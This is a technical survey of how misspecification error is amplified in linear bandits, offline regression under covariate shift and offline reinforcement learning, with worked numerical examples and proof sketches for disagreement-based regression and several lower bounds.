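In drug discovery, finding every promising compound is often better than finding only the best one, since many candidates fail later. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Its ε is how far below the best an action may be and still count as good, written τ here because it is again different from the misspecification. The learner is judged by how many measurements it needs to sort every action correctly as good or not with high probability, regardless of the reward it collects during the search.

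Li and colleagues' algorithm, LinFACT, works in phases and classifies an action once its confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold μ* − τ. For exactly linear rewards, they prove that its expected number of measurements is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound for each instance. This guarantee requires a design chosen to compare pairs of actions instead of estimating each one separately. They also extend the upper bounds to misspecified models.

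With misspecification, the interval must cover the amplified error as well as the noise. By the 2019 argument, a comparison between an action and the best one can be wrong by 2ε(1 + √d) under an optimal design, which is about 0.08 for ten features and an error of 0.01. With these intervals, no amount of data guarantees that the learner can classify an action whose reward is closer to the threshold than this bound. The distance to the threshold has the same role as the gap when the learner wants only the best action, and √d enters in the same way.

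### Which assumptions data can check

It is much easier to show from data that ε is large than that it is small. For any set of observed rewards, a linear program finds the weights with the smallest maximum error, and ε is at least that error. But suppose a learner has queried 400,000 of the million actions in the instance with one rewarding action, and has seen only zeros. The reward may be at any of the other 600,000 actions, even though a model with all weights zero is as sparse as possible and fits the data perfectly.

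Random sampling helps a little. If 300 randomly chosen actions all have errors below some limit, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all actions exceed it. But if there are a million actions, almost 10,000 could still exceed it, and an optimizer may well pick one of them.

The gap is sometimes known in advance. In the cat and dog task, the rule for giving rewards fixes it at 1. When rewards are measured quantities such as sales or potency, there is usually no reason to expect a large gap, and with millions of actions the best two are likely to be close together. The gap-adjusted condition is harder to check, because it requires the model to be exact at the best action, which is the one the learner is looking for. Checking Banerjee and Gopalan's condition requires knowing the rewards of all the actions and then testing up to 17 trillion sets for a problem with 100 actions and ten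 features.

A complete set of past data makes all of this easier. Zhang and colleagues could measure every error in the cat and dog task because they had all 25,000 labels. Such a check applies to new pictures only if they resemble the old ones.

A learner that doesn't know whether ε is small enough compared with the gap can also use SupLinUCB, which needs neither value as an input. If ε is small enough, SupLinUCB's regret stops growing. If not, earlier work still bounds its regret by about √(dn) + ε√d·n, up to logarithmic factors. LinUCB doesn't need ρ as an input either, but it has no such guarantee when the condition fails, since in contextual problems even a tiny error can make it fail completely.

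## Regression on logged data: amplification by distribution shift and a way to avoid it

Bandit algorithms choose their own actions, but a learner often has only a record of actions someone else chose. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. It is hard to simulate patients, customers or students accurately, and experimenting on them can do harm. But such systems produce a log of decisions and outcomes in their normal operation.

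A learner with a fixed log has to fit its reward model to existing records, and can't sample an outlier whose reward the model overestimates. The model's possible error on the actions it then recommends depends on how often those actions appear in the log.

### The density ratio

Suppose a news site has shown each visitor one of 25 articles at random and recorded whether the visitor read it. An input x is a visitor paired with an article, and f*(x) is the probability that the visitor reads the article. The site fits a model to the log and then shows every visitor the article with the highest predicted reward. The visitors' tastes haven't changed, so f* is the same. But only about one in 25 visitors in the log was shown the article the new policy would show them.

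Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, but the mean reward of each input doesn't. The density ratio C measures the size of the shift,

C = max over x of p_test(x) / p_train(x),

where p_train is the distribution of inputs in the log and p_test is the distribution under the new policy. For the news site, C is 25. It is never below 1, and it is infinite if the new policy makes choices that could not have appeared in the log.

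Optimizing a policy causes such a shift whenever it changes the policy. The shift is towards inputs with high predictions, which are often overestimates. Tuning a language model against a learned reward model has the same effect.

A predictor's training error is its mean squared distance from f* under p_train, and its test error is the same quantity under p_test. The test error is at most C times the training error, because no input is more than C times as likely under p_test as under p_train. In the earlier example with 999 ordinary actions and one outlier, least squares had a training error of about 0.0011. The learner then always picked the outlier, so C was 1,000 and the upper bound on the test error was 1.1. The actual test error was 1.0.

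### How least squares amplifies the error

Amortila and colleagues study this problem for a finite class F of predictors. One of them, f̄, is within ε of f* at every input, but the learner has no information about which one it is or about the new distribution.

With unlimited data, least squares picks the predictor with the smallest training error. Its training error is at most ε², because f̄ achieves that, so its test error is at most Cε². Having only n records adds an estimation error of order C·log(|F|/δ)/n, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor of C appears because n records under the shift are about as informative as n/C records without it, which no method can avoid in general. The estimation error vanishes as the log grows, leaving the Cε² term in the bound.

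The root-mean-square error can therefore be √C·ε, an amplification factor of √C. The class also contains a predictor that avoids this amplification, f̄, whose test error is at most ε² under any distribution.

An example with two predictors shows that least squares can do this badly. The recorded rewards are fair coin flips, so f* is 0.5 everywhere, with C = 25 and ε = 0.1. The new distribution is uniform over 4% of the training inputs. The good predictor is 0.6 everywhere. The bad one is 1.0 on that 4% and 0.5 elsewhere.

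| Predictor | Distance from f* on the 4% | Distance from f* elsewhere | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The two predictors have the same training error. If we lower the bad predictor from 1.0 to 0.99 on the 4%, its training error falls to 0.0096, and least squares with unlimited data selects it. Its test error is then 0.24, which is 24 times that of the good predictor. As its value approaches 1.0, this ratio approaches C.

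The uniform bound means the good predictor is off by at most 0.1 everywhere, so its error can't be concentrated in a few places. The predictor that least squares picks need not satisfy this bound, so it may have large errors in a few places.

In this example every true reward is 0.5, so all policies earn the same reward. With a small change, the error leads to lost reward. Suppose each visitor to the news site would read any of 24 articles with probability 0.5 and the remaining one with probability 0.02. The good predictor gives 0.6 for the 24 and 0.12 for the unpopular one. The bad predictor gives exactly 0.5 for the 24 and 0.51 for the unpopular one. Their distances from f* are the same as before, 0.1 everywhere for the good predictor and 0 or 0.49 for the bad one, so least squares again picks the bad one.

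The site then shows every visitor the one article they don't want. It loses 0.48 per visit, nearly five times ε, whereas the good predictor would have lost nothing. The unwanted article can differ between visitors, and then the problem is not visible in each article's overall readership.

If the learner's policy and the best policy both have a density ratio of at most C, then with unlimited data the loss in a one-step problem like this is at most 2√C·ε. The argument is the same as for the 2ε benchmark.

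### Other loss functions and other information

Amortila and colleagues show that when rewards are noisy, minimizing the largest error on the data instead of the average squared error can fail, even though f̄ has a small maximum error. Suppose there is only one input, with reward 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The correct prediction of 0.25 is off by 0.75 whenever the reward is 1, while a prediction of 0.5 is always off by 0.5. Minimizing the largest error therefore favors the wrong prediction of 0.5, no matter how many records there are.

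Average absolute error favors the bad predictor in the two-predictor example by a factor of five, since its average distance from f* is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the good predictor. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) proves that, even without a shift, the average absolute error of least squares can be arbitrarily many times that of the best predictor. A method that corrects this would do well on the distribution of the log, but in the example it would favor the bad predictor even more strongly than least squares does.

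Mixing predictors helps only partly. The star algorithm, a two-stage version of least squares, can output a weighted average of two members of the class. When the two predictors tie, it weights them equally. The mixture is off by 0.3 on the 4%, so its test error is 0.09 instead of 0.25. For large C, the error is still about a quarter of Cε².

A learner that knows the new distribution can weight each record by its density ratio. In the example, the 4% would get a weight of 25 and everything else zero, and least squares would choose the good predictor. For when the ratio is unknown, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for a related problem, estimating a mean under the new distribution, by learning the two distributions or the ratio between them. But when the learner is optimizing a policy, the new distribution depends on the model it is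 about to fit.

The learner can also do without a reward model by using importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value from the log. It multiplies each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of choosing that action, divided by the old policy's probability. On the news site, this means keeping the records in which the random choice matched the new policy's and averaging their rewards. A thousand records would contain about 40 matches, enough to tell a policy worth 0.5 from one worth 0.02.

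The error of this estimate is of order √(C·log(1/δ)/n), which does not depend on ε. A site that records its own choice probabilities and has a reasonable list of candidate policies can therefore avoid misspecification error. Jiang and Xie note that companies use this approach for one-step problems. It fails for long sequences of decisions because the ratios multiply. Ten steps with a ratio of 25 each give a product of about 10^14. Methods for such problems usually use regression instead, which is one reason to want a regression method that doesn't amplify misspecification error.

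### Comparing predictors only where they disagree

Amortila and colleagues call their method disagreement-based regression. It uses the log, the class F and a threshold τ, which they set to 3ε. For any two predictors f and g, a filter W(x) equals 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ by at least τ, and 0 otherwise. The score of f against g is

L(f, g) = average over the log of W(x) · [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²],

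where y is the recorded reward. A positive score means that f fits worse than g on the inputs where they clearly disagree. The method compares each f with every g in the class, takes the highest of those scores, and chooses the f for which this highest score is lowest:

f̂ = the f in F that minimizes max over g in F of L(f, g).

In the two-predictor example, τ is 0.3. On 96% of the inputs, the good predictor gives 0.6 and the bad one gives 0.5. These differ by less than τ, so the filter drops those inputs. On the other 4%, the good predictor gives 0.6 and the bad one gives 0.99, so the filter keeps those inputs. With unlimited data, the bad predictor's score against the good one is 0.04 × (0.2401 − 0.01), or about 0.009, and the good predictor's score against the bad one is about −0.009. Each predictor scores 0 against itself, so the highest score is about 0.009 for the bad predictor and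 0 for the good one. The method picks the good predictor because its highest score is lower.

Least squares selected the bad predictor because it was slightly better on 96% of the inputs, and the filter removes exactly those inputs. Dropping them is safe because wherever f is within 3ε of f̄, it is within 4ε of the truth, which is good enough if we accept an error of a constant multiple of ε.

Ideally the learner would compare every predictor with f̄ alone. f̄ is unknown, but it is in the class, so the maximum over g includes that comparison. Subtracting g's squared error cancels the noise in the rewards on average. Without the subtraction, a predictor could get a bad score just because one of the filters kept many noisy inputs.

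### The proof in three steps

The first step shows that f̄ can't lose a comparison when data are unlimited. At any input the filter keeps, f differs from f̄ by at least τ, and f̄ is within ε of the truth, so f is off by at least τ − ε. If τ is at least 2ε, then f is off by at least ε, and f̄ is off by at most ε. So no predictor has a negative score against f̄, and f̄ has no positive score against any predictor.

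The second step deals with finite data. With high probability, the true score of every f against f̄ is at most twice its measured score plus a term s of order log(|F|/δ)/n. The random error shrinks like 1/n, rather than the usual 1/√n, because the variance of each term in the score is at most 12 times the true score, so a predictor with a small true score also has little noise in its measured score. The proof needs τ to be 3ε instead of 2ε for this variance bound, because f is then off by at least twice as much as f̄ at every input the filter keeps.

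The third step compares the chosen predictor f̂ with f̄. The true scores of f̄ are never positive, so its measured scores are at most s/2. The method chose f̂ to minimize the highest measured score, so the measured score of f̂ against f̄ is also at most s/2. By the second step, the true score of f̂ against f̄ is at most 2s.

This bounds the test error. Inputs where f̂ is within 4ε of the truth contribute at most 16ε². At all other inputs the filter must have kept the comparison with f̄, so the squared error there is ε² plus an excess that averages at most 2s on the training distribution. Under the new distribution the excess can be C times as large. The total is

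test error ≤ 17ε² + O(C·log(|F|/δ)/n).

In the bound for disagreement-based regression, the density ratio multiplies only the part of the error that shrinks with more data, whereas in the bound for least squares it multiplies the whole training error, including ε². When the class is realizable, disagreement-based regression achieves the same rate as least squares, so avoiding the amplification of ε² requires at most a constant factor more data.

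### What the guarantee is worth

The new guarantee has a factor of 17, so for C below 17 the bound of Cε² for least squares with unlimited data is better. In the example with C = 25, the new method guarantees a test error of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for least squares, although the new method actually achieves 0.01.

The advantage grows with C. The proof also implies that, with unlimited data, f̂ is within 4ε of the truth on essentially every input the log covers, so a policy that follows it loses at most 8ε. The corresponding bound for least squares is 10ε at C = 25 and 63ε at C = 1,000.

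Amortila and colleagues can reduce the constant from 17 to 10 by setting τ to 2ε, but the estimation error is then of order C·√(log(|F|/δ)/n). With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, reducing that error to ε² takes about 6 million records instead of 2,500. They don't know the best possible constant, or whether a smaller one necessarily requires more data.

The guarantee doesn't contradict the √d lower bound for bandits. In the instance with a million actions, if the log records uniformly random choices, C is a million for any policy that always picks the same action. The estimation term is then small only if there are many more records than actions, and a learner with that much data could have found the rewarding action without a model. The method is useful when C is moderate but the number of inputs is enormous, as on the news site, where no visitor needs to appear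 twice.

The learner doesn't have to know ε either. It can run the method for a series of thresholds, each double the last, and at each one keep every predictor whose highest score is close to zero. It then finds the smallest threshold at which it kept a predictor that it also kept at every larger threshold, and outputs that predictor. With high probability it keeps f̄ at every threshold from 3ε up, so the threshold it chooses is no larger than the first one in the series above 3ε. That threshold may be almost 6ε, which raises the constant in the guarantee from 17 to as much as 50. The learner still doesn't find out whether ε is small.

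### Computation

Amortila and colleagues say the method "does not appear to be computationally tractable", and no efficient version is known. A linear model with ten weights, each on a grid of 100 values, gives a class of 10^20 predictors. With the constants in the proof, C = 25, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 6.6 million records are enough to bring the estimation term down to ε². But comparing every pair of predictors would take 10^40 comparisons. The learner can solve for the weights directly in least squares, but this method's filter switches inputs on and off as the weights change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex, and standard optimization methods are not guaranteed to find its minimum.

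A related problem suggests how serious this could be. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study models that generate a sequence of H tokens one at a time in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between probability distributions over whole sequences. Standard training, which maximizes the probability of each next token, can multiply the misspecification error by a factor proportional to H. A different estimator reduces this factor to a constant. Like disagreement-based regression, it compares pairs of models, minimizes the worst comparison, and is impractical to compute.

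For a simple class of such models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor, or even one that grows somewhat faster than any power of log H. Their theorem does not rule out factors such as √H. For the case of two possible tokens, they also give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves a factor of order H/K for any constant K.

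This shows that data can contain enough information to avoid amplification even when no fast algorithm can extract it. But it doesn't settle whether disagreement-based regression has an efficient version, since the setting and the measure of error are different.

Rohatgi and colleagues also reduce the computation their estimator needs by using it only to choose among several models, which they train by the standard method on separate parts of the data. The same approach would work for disagreement-based regression, because its guarantee holds for any finite class, including a shortlist of 20 models fitted on other data. That takes only 400 comparisons and, with the same constants as before, about 900,000 records. But ε is then the largest error of the best model on the shortlist. If least squares produced all 20, they may all be badly wrong in the same rarely logged region, and choosing among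 them would not correct that error.

### When the error is small only on average

The guarantee depends on f̄ being accurate at every input. If we know only that its error is small on average, the class might contain nothing but the bad predictor from the example. Any learner that must output a member of the class would then amplify the error by a factor of √C again.

A low error on held-out records from the same log doesn't rule this out, because the bad predictor also has a low error on them. The site could check the 4% separately if it had enough records, but it would have to know which 4% to check.

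Work since 2024 has mostly changed the assumptions instead of making the method practical. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) covers kernel methods, which fit smooth functions from very large classes. It replaces the bound on the largest density ratio with a weaker condition on its moments, and cuts off extreme weights. Its results concern convergence to a target outside the class, not how much a fixed error ε grows.

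There is little evidence so far on how often amplification causes problems in practice, and Amortila and colleagues leave the question open. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) reports small experiments on learners that choose which inputs to label and so shift their own training data. When the true curve was cubic and the model was badly misspecified, selection rules that weighted informative inputs much more heavily than representative ones had higher test error than random sampling.

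## Offline reinforcement learning: which kind of coverage decides the amplification

On the news site, each choice earned its reward at once and had no effect on the next visitor. A doctor's choice of treatment also changes the patient's condition at the next visit. A record of such a decision contains the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. An offline learner has to find a good policy for the whole sequence of decisions from a fixed set of these records. Most methods use regression, so the model's error can enter at every step.

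### Values, backups and completeness

Much of the theory discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and equals 100 when γ is 0.99. The optimal value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

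The log doesn't contain these totals, only single steps. The Bellman backup of a function f uses single steps to look one step ahead:

(Tf)(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ],

where the average is over the rewards and next states that can follow s and a. Q* is the function that this operation leaves unchanged. A learner can estimate Tf by regression, with r + γ · max f(s′, a′) as the label of each record.

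For this to work, the model class F must be able to represent the backup Tf of each f in F. In their 2024 paper on disagreement-based regression, Amortila and colleagues assume approximate completeness, meaning that for every f in F, some member of F is within ε of Tf at every state and action. They also assume that some member of F is within ε of its own backup. When γ = 0, every backup is the mean reward, so ε is the misspecification error of a bandit.

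Suppose f is within e of its own backup everywhere, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value under f. Each step adds at most e, before discounting, to the amount by which f overestimates the value of the agent's policy, so the total overestimate is at most e/(1−γ). By the same argument, f underestimates the value of the best policy by at most e/(1−γ), so the agent loses at most 2e/(1−γ) compared with the best policy. With e = ε, this bound is the bandit benchmark of 2ε multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

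### Two measures of coverage

Concentrability is the density ratio of the previous section, extended to sequences and to every policy the model class can produce. Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the log with that state and action. Then

C_conc = max over π, s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Bounding the Bellman transfer coefficient is a weaker condition, which requires only that errors of the kind the model class can produce be detectable in the log. For each f, let g be the member of F closest to Tf. The coefficient C_transfer is the largest ratio, over all f and all policies, of the average of (f − g)² under the policy to its average under the log. It is never larger than C_conc, because no state-action pair is more than C_conc times as common under a policy as in the log.

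In a linear model, f − g is itself a linear function of the features, so only the features matter. If Σ_π and Σ_μ are the averages of φφᵀ under the policy and the log, then

C_transfer = max over π and θ of (θᵀΣ_πθ) / (θᵀΣ_μθ).

The two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier example with 999 ordinary actions of feature 0.1 and one outlier of feature 1, suppose the log contains only the outlier. Concentrability is infinite because the ordinary actions never appear, but the transfer coefficient is 1, the best possible value, because the outlier's reward determines the only weight.

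If the linear model is exact, this weaker coverage is enough, because an error that is small in every direction the logged data covers is small, up to a factor of √C_transfer, on any action a policy might choose. A misspecified model also has residuals, the part of the reward that the linear model can't fit, and the residuals at other actions give no information about the residual at a given action, however similar their features are.

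### What each kind of coverage allows

Under concentrability, Amortila and colleagues can avoid the amplification. They take a standard offline method, which looks for a function f that fits its own labels r + γ · max f(s′, a′) about as well as any other member of the class does. They then add the filter from disagreement-based regression, so that the comparison covers only records where two candidates clearly differ. With n records and failure probability δ, the loss is at most of order

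ε/(1−γ) + (1/(1−γ)) · √(C_conc · log(|F|/δ)/n).

The first term of the corresponding bound for the standard method is ε√C_conc/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and C_conc = 100, the filter lowers that term from 1 to 0.1, ignoring constants.

A learner with good concentrability could also eliminate the misspecification by ignoring F and estimating each state separately, but the number of records it needs would then grow with the number of states. In the bound above, the number of records depends only on C_conc, the horizon and the logarithm of the size of the class.

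When the transfer coefficient is the only coverage measure that is finite, a loss of order ε√C_transfer is unavoidable. Amortila and colleagues derive this from bandit lower bounds published in 2019, whose constructions they say extend to offline learning. The earlier instance with a million actions, 11,053 features, ε = 0.001 and a single reward of 0.01 shows how this can work.

Suppose the log comes from a near-optimal design, which needs at most about 98,700 different actions. In a one-step problem, C_transfer is the largest value of φᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ over all actions. This is the quantity g(ρ) that the design keeps below 2d, so C_transfer is at most 22,106. If the reward is on one of the roughly 901,300 actions outside the design, every record has a reward of 0, no matter how many records there are. The learner can't do better than guess, so it almost certainly loses 0.01, or 10ε. This loss is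 within a factor of about 15 of ε√C_transfer, which is at most about 149ε. The gap comes from the logarithm in the bandit bound and the slack in the design.

### Reconciling the result with the bandit bound

The guarantee under concentrability is compatible with the √d lower bound for bandits because the guarantee requires many more records than actions on the instance with one rewarding action. The following calculation, which is not in Amortila and colleagues' paper, gives both coefficients for that instance when the logged actions are uniformly random.

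The features are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, which we can draw at random. The average of φφᵀ is then close to the identity matrix divided by d, so φᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ is close to d for every action. The transfer coefficient is therefore about d, or 11,000, and its square root is the familiar √d, about 105. The concentrability is k, or one million.

| Log | C_transfer | C_conc |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal design | at most 22,106 | infinite |
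| Uniform over all actions | about 11,000 | 1,000,000 |

Using a different log would change little. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem implies that the transfer coefficient is at least d for every log. The concentrability is at least k, since at least one action makes up at most 1/k of the records.

With a uniform log, the guarantee without amplification applies, but its estimation term contains √(k/n), so the number of records has to grow in proportion to k. Suppose F consists of a million predictors, one for each possible position of the reward, and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then about 17. Ignoring constants, the estimation term falls to ε only after about 17 trillion records, or 17 million for each action. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 17 million rewards gives an action's mean to within about 0.00024, so the learner could find the action with reward 0.01 without using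 the features.

Amortila and colleagues also avoid the amplification when the learner collects its own data over T episodes of H steps. They use coverability, the concentrability of the best possible data distribution. Misspecification adds only order εHT to the regret, with no coverage factor. In a bandit with k actions, coverability is k, so the estimation term grows with √(kT), as it does for an algorithm that ignores the features.

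The amplification also depends on the features, since √C_transfer is a worst case. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* proves that, with data collected in advance, the amplification is only logarithmic for kernel models of one variable whose spectrum decreases steadily. It is a power of a logarithm for products of such kernels in several variables.

### When the log covers only one good policy

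Concentrability requires the log to represent every policy the class can produce, including terrible ones. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we should not expect a driving log to contain many cars going off a cliff. They therefore assume only single-policy coverage, which means that the log covers one comparator policy, and they require the learner to do about as well as that policy. In their linear version, the log has to cover the comparator's average feature vector at each step.

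Their measure of misspecification is the inherent Bellman error ε_BE, the largest error a linear function can make in representing the backup of another linear function. If the log covers the whole state space, ordinary value iteration, which applies the backup one step at a time, has a loss proportional to ε_BE times a polynomial in d and the horizon H. Zanette and colleagues had shown that a learner exploring online also has a loss linear in this error. With single-policy coverage, Golowich and Moitra's algorithm guarantees only

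coverage coefficient × polynomial in d and H × (√ε_BE + 1/√n).

For an inherent Bellman error of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times as large. The ratio grows without limit as the error shrinks. Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root, even with two features, two steps and unlimited data.

The proof starts with a state in which the agent has two actions. With ε_BE = 0.0001, the features are (1, 1.00005) for one action and (−1, 0.99995) for the other. The agent can learn from the log that the second feature has weight 1, but the log contains no information about the weight of the first, which may be 1 or −1. The comparator chooses each action with probability 1/2, so its average features are (0, 1) and its expected reward is 1 whichever weight is correct.

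A learner that relies only on what it knows prefers the first action by a margin of 0.0001. If the unknown weight is −1, that action has a reward of 0.00005, and the learner loses almost 1. In a nearly identical state where the differences are reversed, the same rule picks the other action. A difference as small as the inherent Bellman error can therefore change which action the learner picks.

Choosing at random would solve the problem in these two states, so Golowich and Moitra add about 1/√ε_BE more levels of states, here 100, in which the second feature differs more and more between the actions. At the last level, the two values are about 1.01 and 0.99, so choosing at random loses about 0.01. The learner must therefore randomize at the first level and commit to one action at the last. But neighbouring levels differ by only 0.0001, and the learner can't tell which of them an earlier action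 leads to, so it has to behave almost identically on both. Roughly, moving from an even mix to a single action over 100 levels means changing the action probabilities by about 0.01 between some pair of neighbouring levels, and the unknown weight can turn that change into a loss of the same size.

The algorithm that achieves the square root adds randomness to its choice of actions. It draws weights from a normal distribution around its current estimate, with standard deviation σ, and takes the action that looks best under those weights. This makes its behaviour change smoothly between similar states. Apart from factors of d and H, the randomness adds about σ to the performance loss, and the remaining sensitivity to small errors adds about ε_BE/σ. The best choice is σ = √ε_BE, which makes both terms √ε_BE.

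The comparator policy in this construction is suboptimal. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be linear in ε_BE when the log covers an optimal policy.

### Failure without any misspecification

Outside linear models, covering an optimal policy may not be enough even when ε = 0. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct a class of four functions that contains Q* and the backup of each of its members. The log covers the optimal policy well, with a coefficient of at most 2.

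The agent first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount Δ. The better action leads to one large group of intermediate states, and the other leads to a second group. Every state in the first group leads to a final state where the logged action is right, while every state in the second leads to a final state where the right action is one of two that the log never contains. All the intermediate states have the same optimal value, so the agent can't use the functions in the class to tell which group a state belongs to.

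The learner must therefore find out which first action leads to the safe group. It can compare the rewards of the two actions, which takes about 1/Δ² records. Or it can look for an intermediate state that appears both in a record of a first step and in a record of a second step, which takes about √|S| records when there are |S| states. With 10^12 states and Δ = 0.001, either method takes about a million records, up to constant factors, to choose between four functions. To reduce the loss to a small α, the number of records must be at least on the order of 1/α times the smaller of 1/Δ² and √|S|.

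Golowich and Moitra's guarantee still holds for linear models with ε_BE = 0, because it requires the backup of every linear function to be linear. Here, only four functions have to satisfy such a condition. Liu, Snyder and Wei also identify assumptions that make learning possible again, such as a clear gap between the best action and the others, or a penalty for deviating from a reference policy.

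Liu, Snyder and Wei's instance is a pure coverage failure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes coverage failures, which call for more or better data, from misspecification failures, which call for a richer model class. For cases where both occur, it describes the interaction between approximation, estimation and coverage errors as not fully understood, and lists sharp bounds with practical algorithms as an open problem.

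### Evaluating a fixed policy

Amplification can occur even when the learner doesn't choose between policies. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) study a learner that only estimates the value of every state under one fixed policy. They assume unlimited data and ask how many times larger the learner's error must be than that of the best linear approximation, a ratio they call the approximation factor.

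The approximation factor is infinite in a small example similar to their constructions. From state A, the agent receives no reward and moves to state B, where it stays forever and receives the same reward r at every step. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 10r and the value of A is 9r. There is one feature, equal to 0.9 in A and 1 in B, so the weight 10r represents both values exactly. But the log contains only transitions from A to B, which show only that A is worth 0.9 times as much as B, and every weight satisfies this. Since r could be 1 or −1, any estimate of B's value is off by at least 10 in one of the two cases, even though the best linear approximation has no error.

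The log covers the feature well here, since 1²/0.9² is only about 1.2, but completeness fails. For most weights, the backup isn't a multiple of the feature, because the reward r is added in B but not in A.

If the feature in A is 0.95 instead, the best weight for r = 1 is about 9.74, which gives an error of about 0.26 in both states. Any estimate is still off by at least 10 for r = 1 or r = −1, so the approximation factor is at least 39.

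The standard algorithm for this problem is least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD). It solves for weights whose predictions agree with their own one-step backups on average, when weighted by each feature. To do this, it must invert a matrix A, the average of φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári prove that LSTD's factor for the maximum error is at most 1 + (1+γ)/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of A. In the example with feature 0.95, A is the single number 0.95 × (0.95 − 0.9) = 0.0475, so the bound is 41, close to the 39 that no estimator can avoid. In the original example, A is 0 and can't be inverted.

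For the maximum error, their results are as follows:

| States in the log | What the learner sees | Best possible approximation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Only some | States or just their features | Of order 1/σ, possibly infinite |
| All | Just the features | 2/(1−γ) |
| All | The states themselves | 1 |

The first row gives the factor up to constants when γ is large enough and σ is at most 1−γ. In the second row, the estimate can be nonlinear; if it must be linear, the guarantee rises to 1 + 2/(1−γ). Both full-coverage rows assume unlimited data. The methods that achieve these factors may need enough records to estimate every state, or every distinct feature vector, separately.

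If the learner sees only features and the error is averaged over the log, the amplification factor may not be finite, even when the log contains every state. The worst cases involve a state that is rare in the log but often follows a common one. An error at the rare state barely changes the average, but it carries over to the value of the common state.

### How the horizon multiplies the loss

With a simulator, a learner can start from any state and take any action, so coverage is no longer a constraint. In 2019, Lattimore and colleagues extended their bandit algorithm to this case, with ε as the largest error in the values of any policy. They compute a near-optimal design over state-action pairs, simulate the current policy from each pair in the design, and extend the estimated values to all other pairs by least squares. The new policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in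 each state, and the procedure repeats. The resulting loss is of order

ε√d/(1−γ)².

The factor √d comes from the design, as in a bandit. The horizon factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because the errors compound in two stages. In each round of policy iteration, the value estimates can be off by order ε√d, and over many rounds the error in the estimated optimal values can grow to order ε√d/(1−γ). A policy that acts on those estimates can then lose up to 2/(1−γ) times their error. With γ = 0.99, the two stages together can multiply the error by order 10,000.

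Lattimore and colleagues wrote that they believed the squared horizon could not be improved. Later planners did improve it:

| Planner | Loss | Simulator queries | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and colleagues | ε√d/(1−γ)² | d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | Any |
| Confident MC-Politex | ε√d/(1−γ) | d/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁵) | Already visited |
| CAPI-QPI-Plan | ε√d/(1−γ) | d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | Already visited |

All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last planner is from *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022). If each value estimate is accurate to within ω, the planner changes the policy's action in a state only when the new action's estimated value is more than 2ω higher, so a change never makes the policy worse.

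When the policy keeps its old action, the best alternative appears better by at most 2ω, so it is actually better by at most 4ω. Once the policy stops changing, each step therefore loses at most 4ω, and the total loss is at most 4ω/(1−γ). Ordinary policy iteration also switches actions when the apparent improvement is only estimation error, and these mistakes can accumulate across iterations.

Weisz and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. To guarantee a loss of at most α, a planner may need a number of queries exponential in

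dε² / (α²(1−γ)²).

This bound has the same form as the bandit bound, with α(1−γ) in place of the tolerated loss. Achieving a loss much smaller than ε√d/(1−γ) therefore requires exponentially many queries in the worst case. So for planning with a simulator, one factor of the horizon is necessary but a second is not. The optimal number of queries is still unknown, because the upper and lower bounds on it differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)².

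For exploration without a simulator, the lower bound of Zanette and colleagues grows with the number of steps H, and their algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors. Amortila and colleagues believe that one factor of H is also necessary under coverability, but they list this as an open question. When the learner is penalized for moving away from a reference policy, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds with a separate misspecification term. It also leaves open whether the bounds' dependence on the horizon can be improved and whether a matching lower bound exists.

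## 2025 and 2026: optimizing against an imperfect reward model

A language model samples its response to a prompt at random, and some responses are better than others. Developers often collect ratings for a sample of responses, fit a reward model to the ratings, and use it to select or reinforce good responses. The optimizer can generate any number of new responses at this stage, but no more ratings are collected, so generating them provides no further information about their true rewards.

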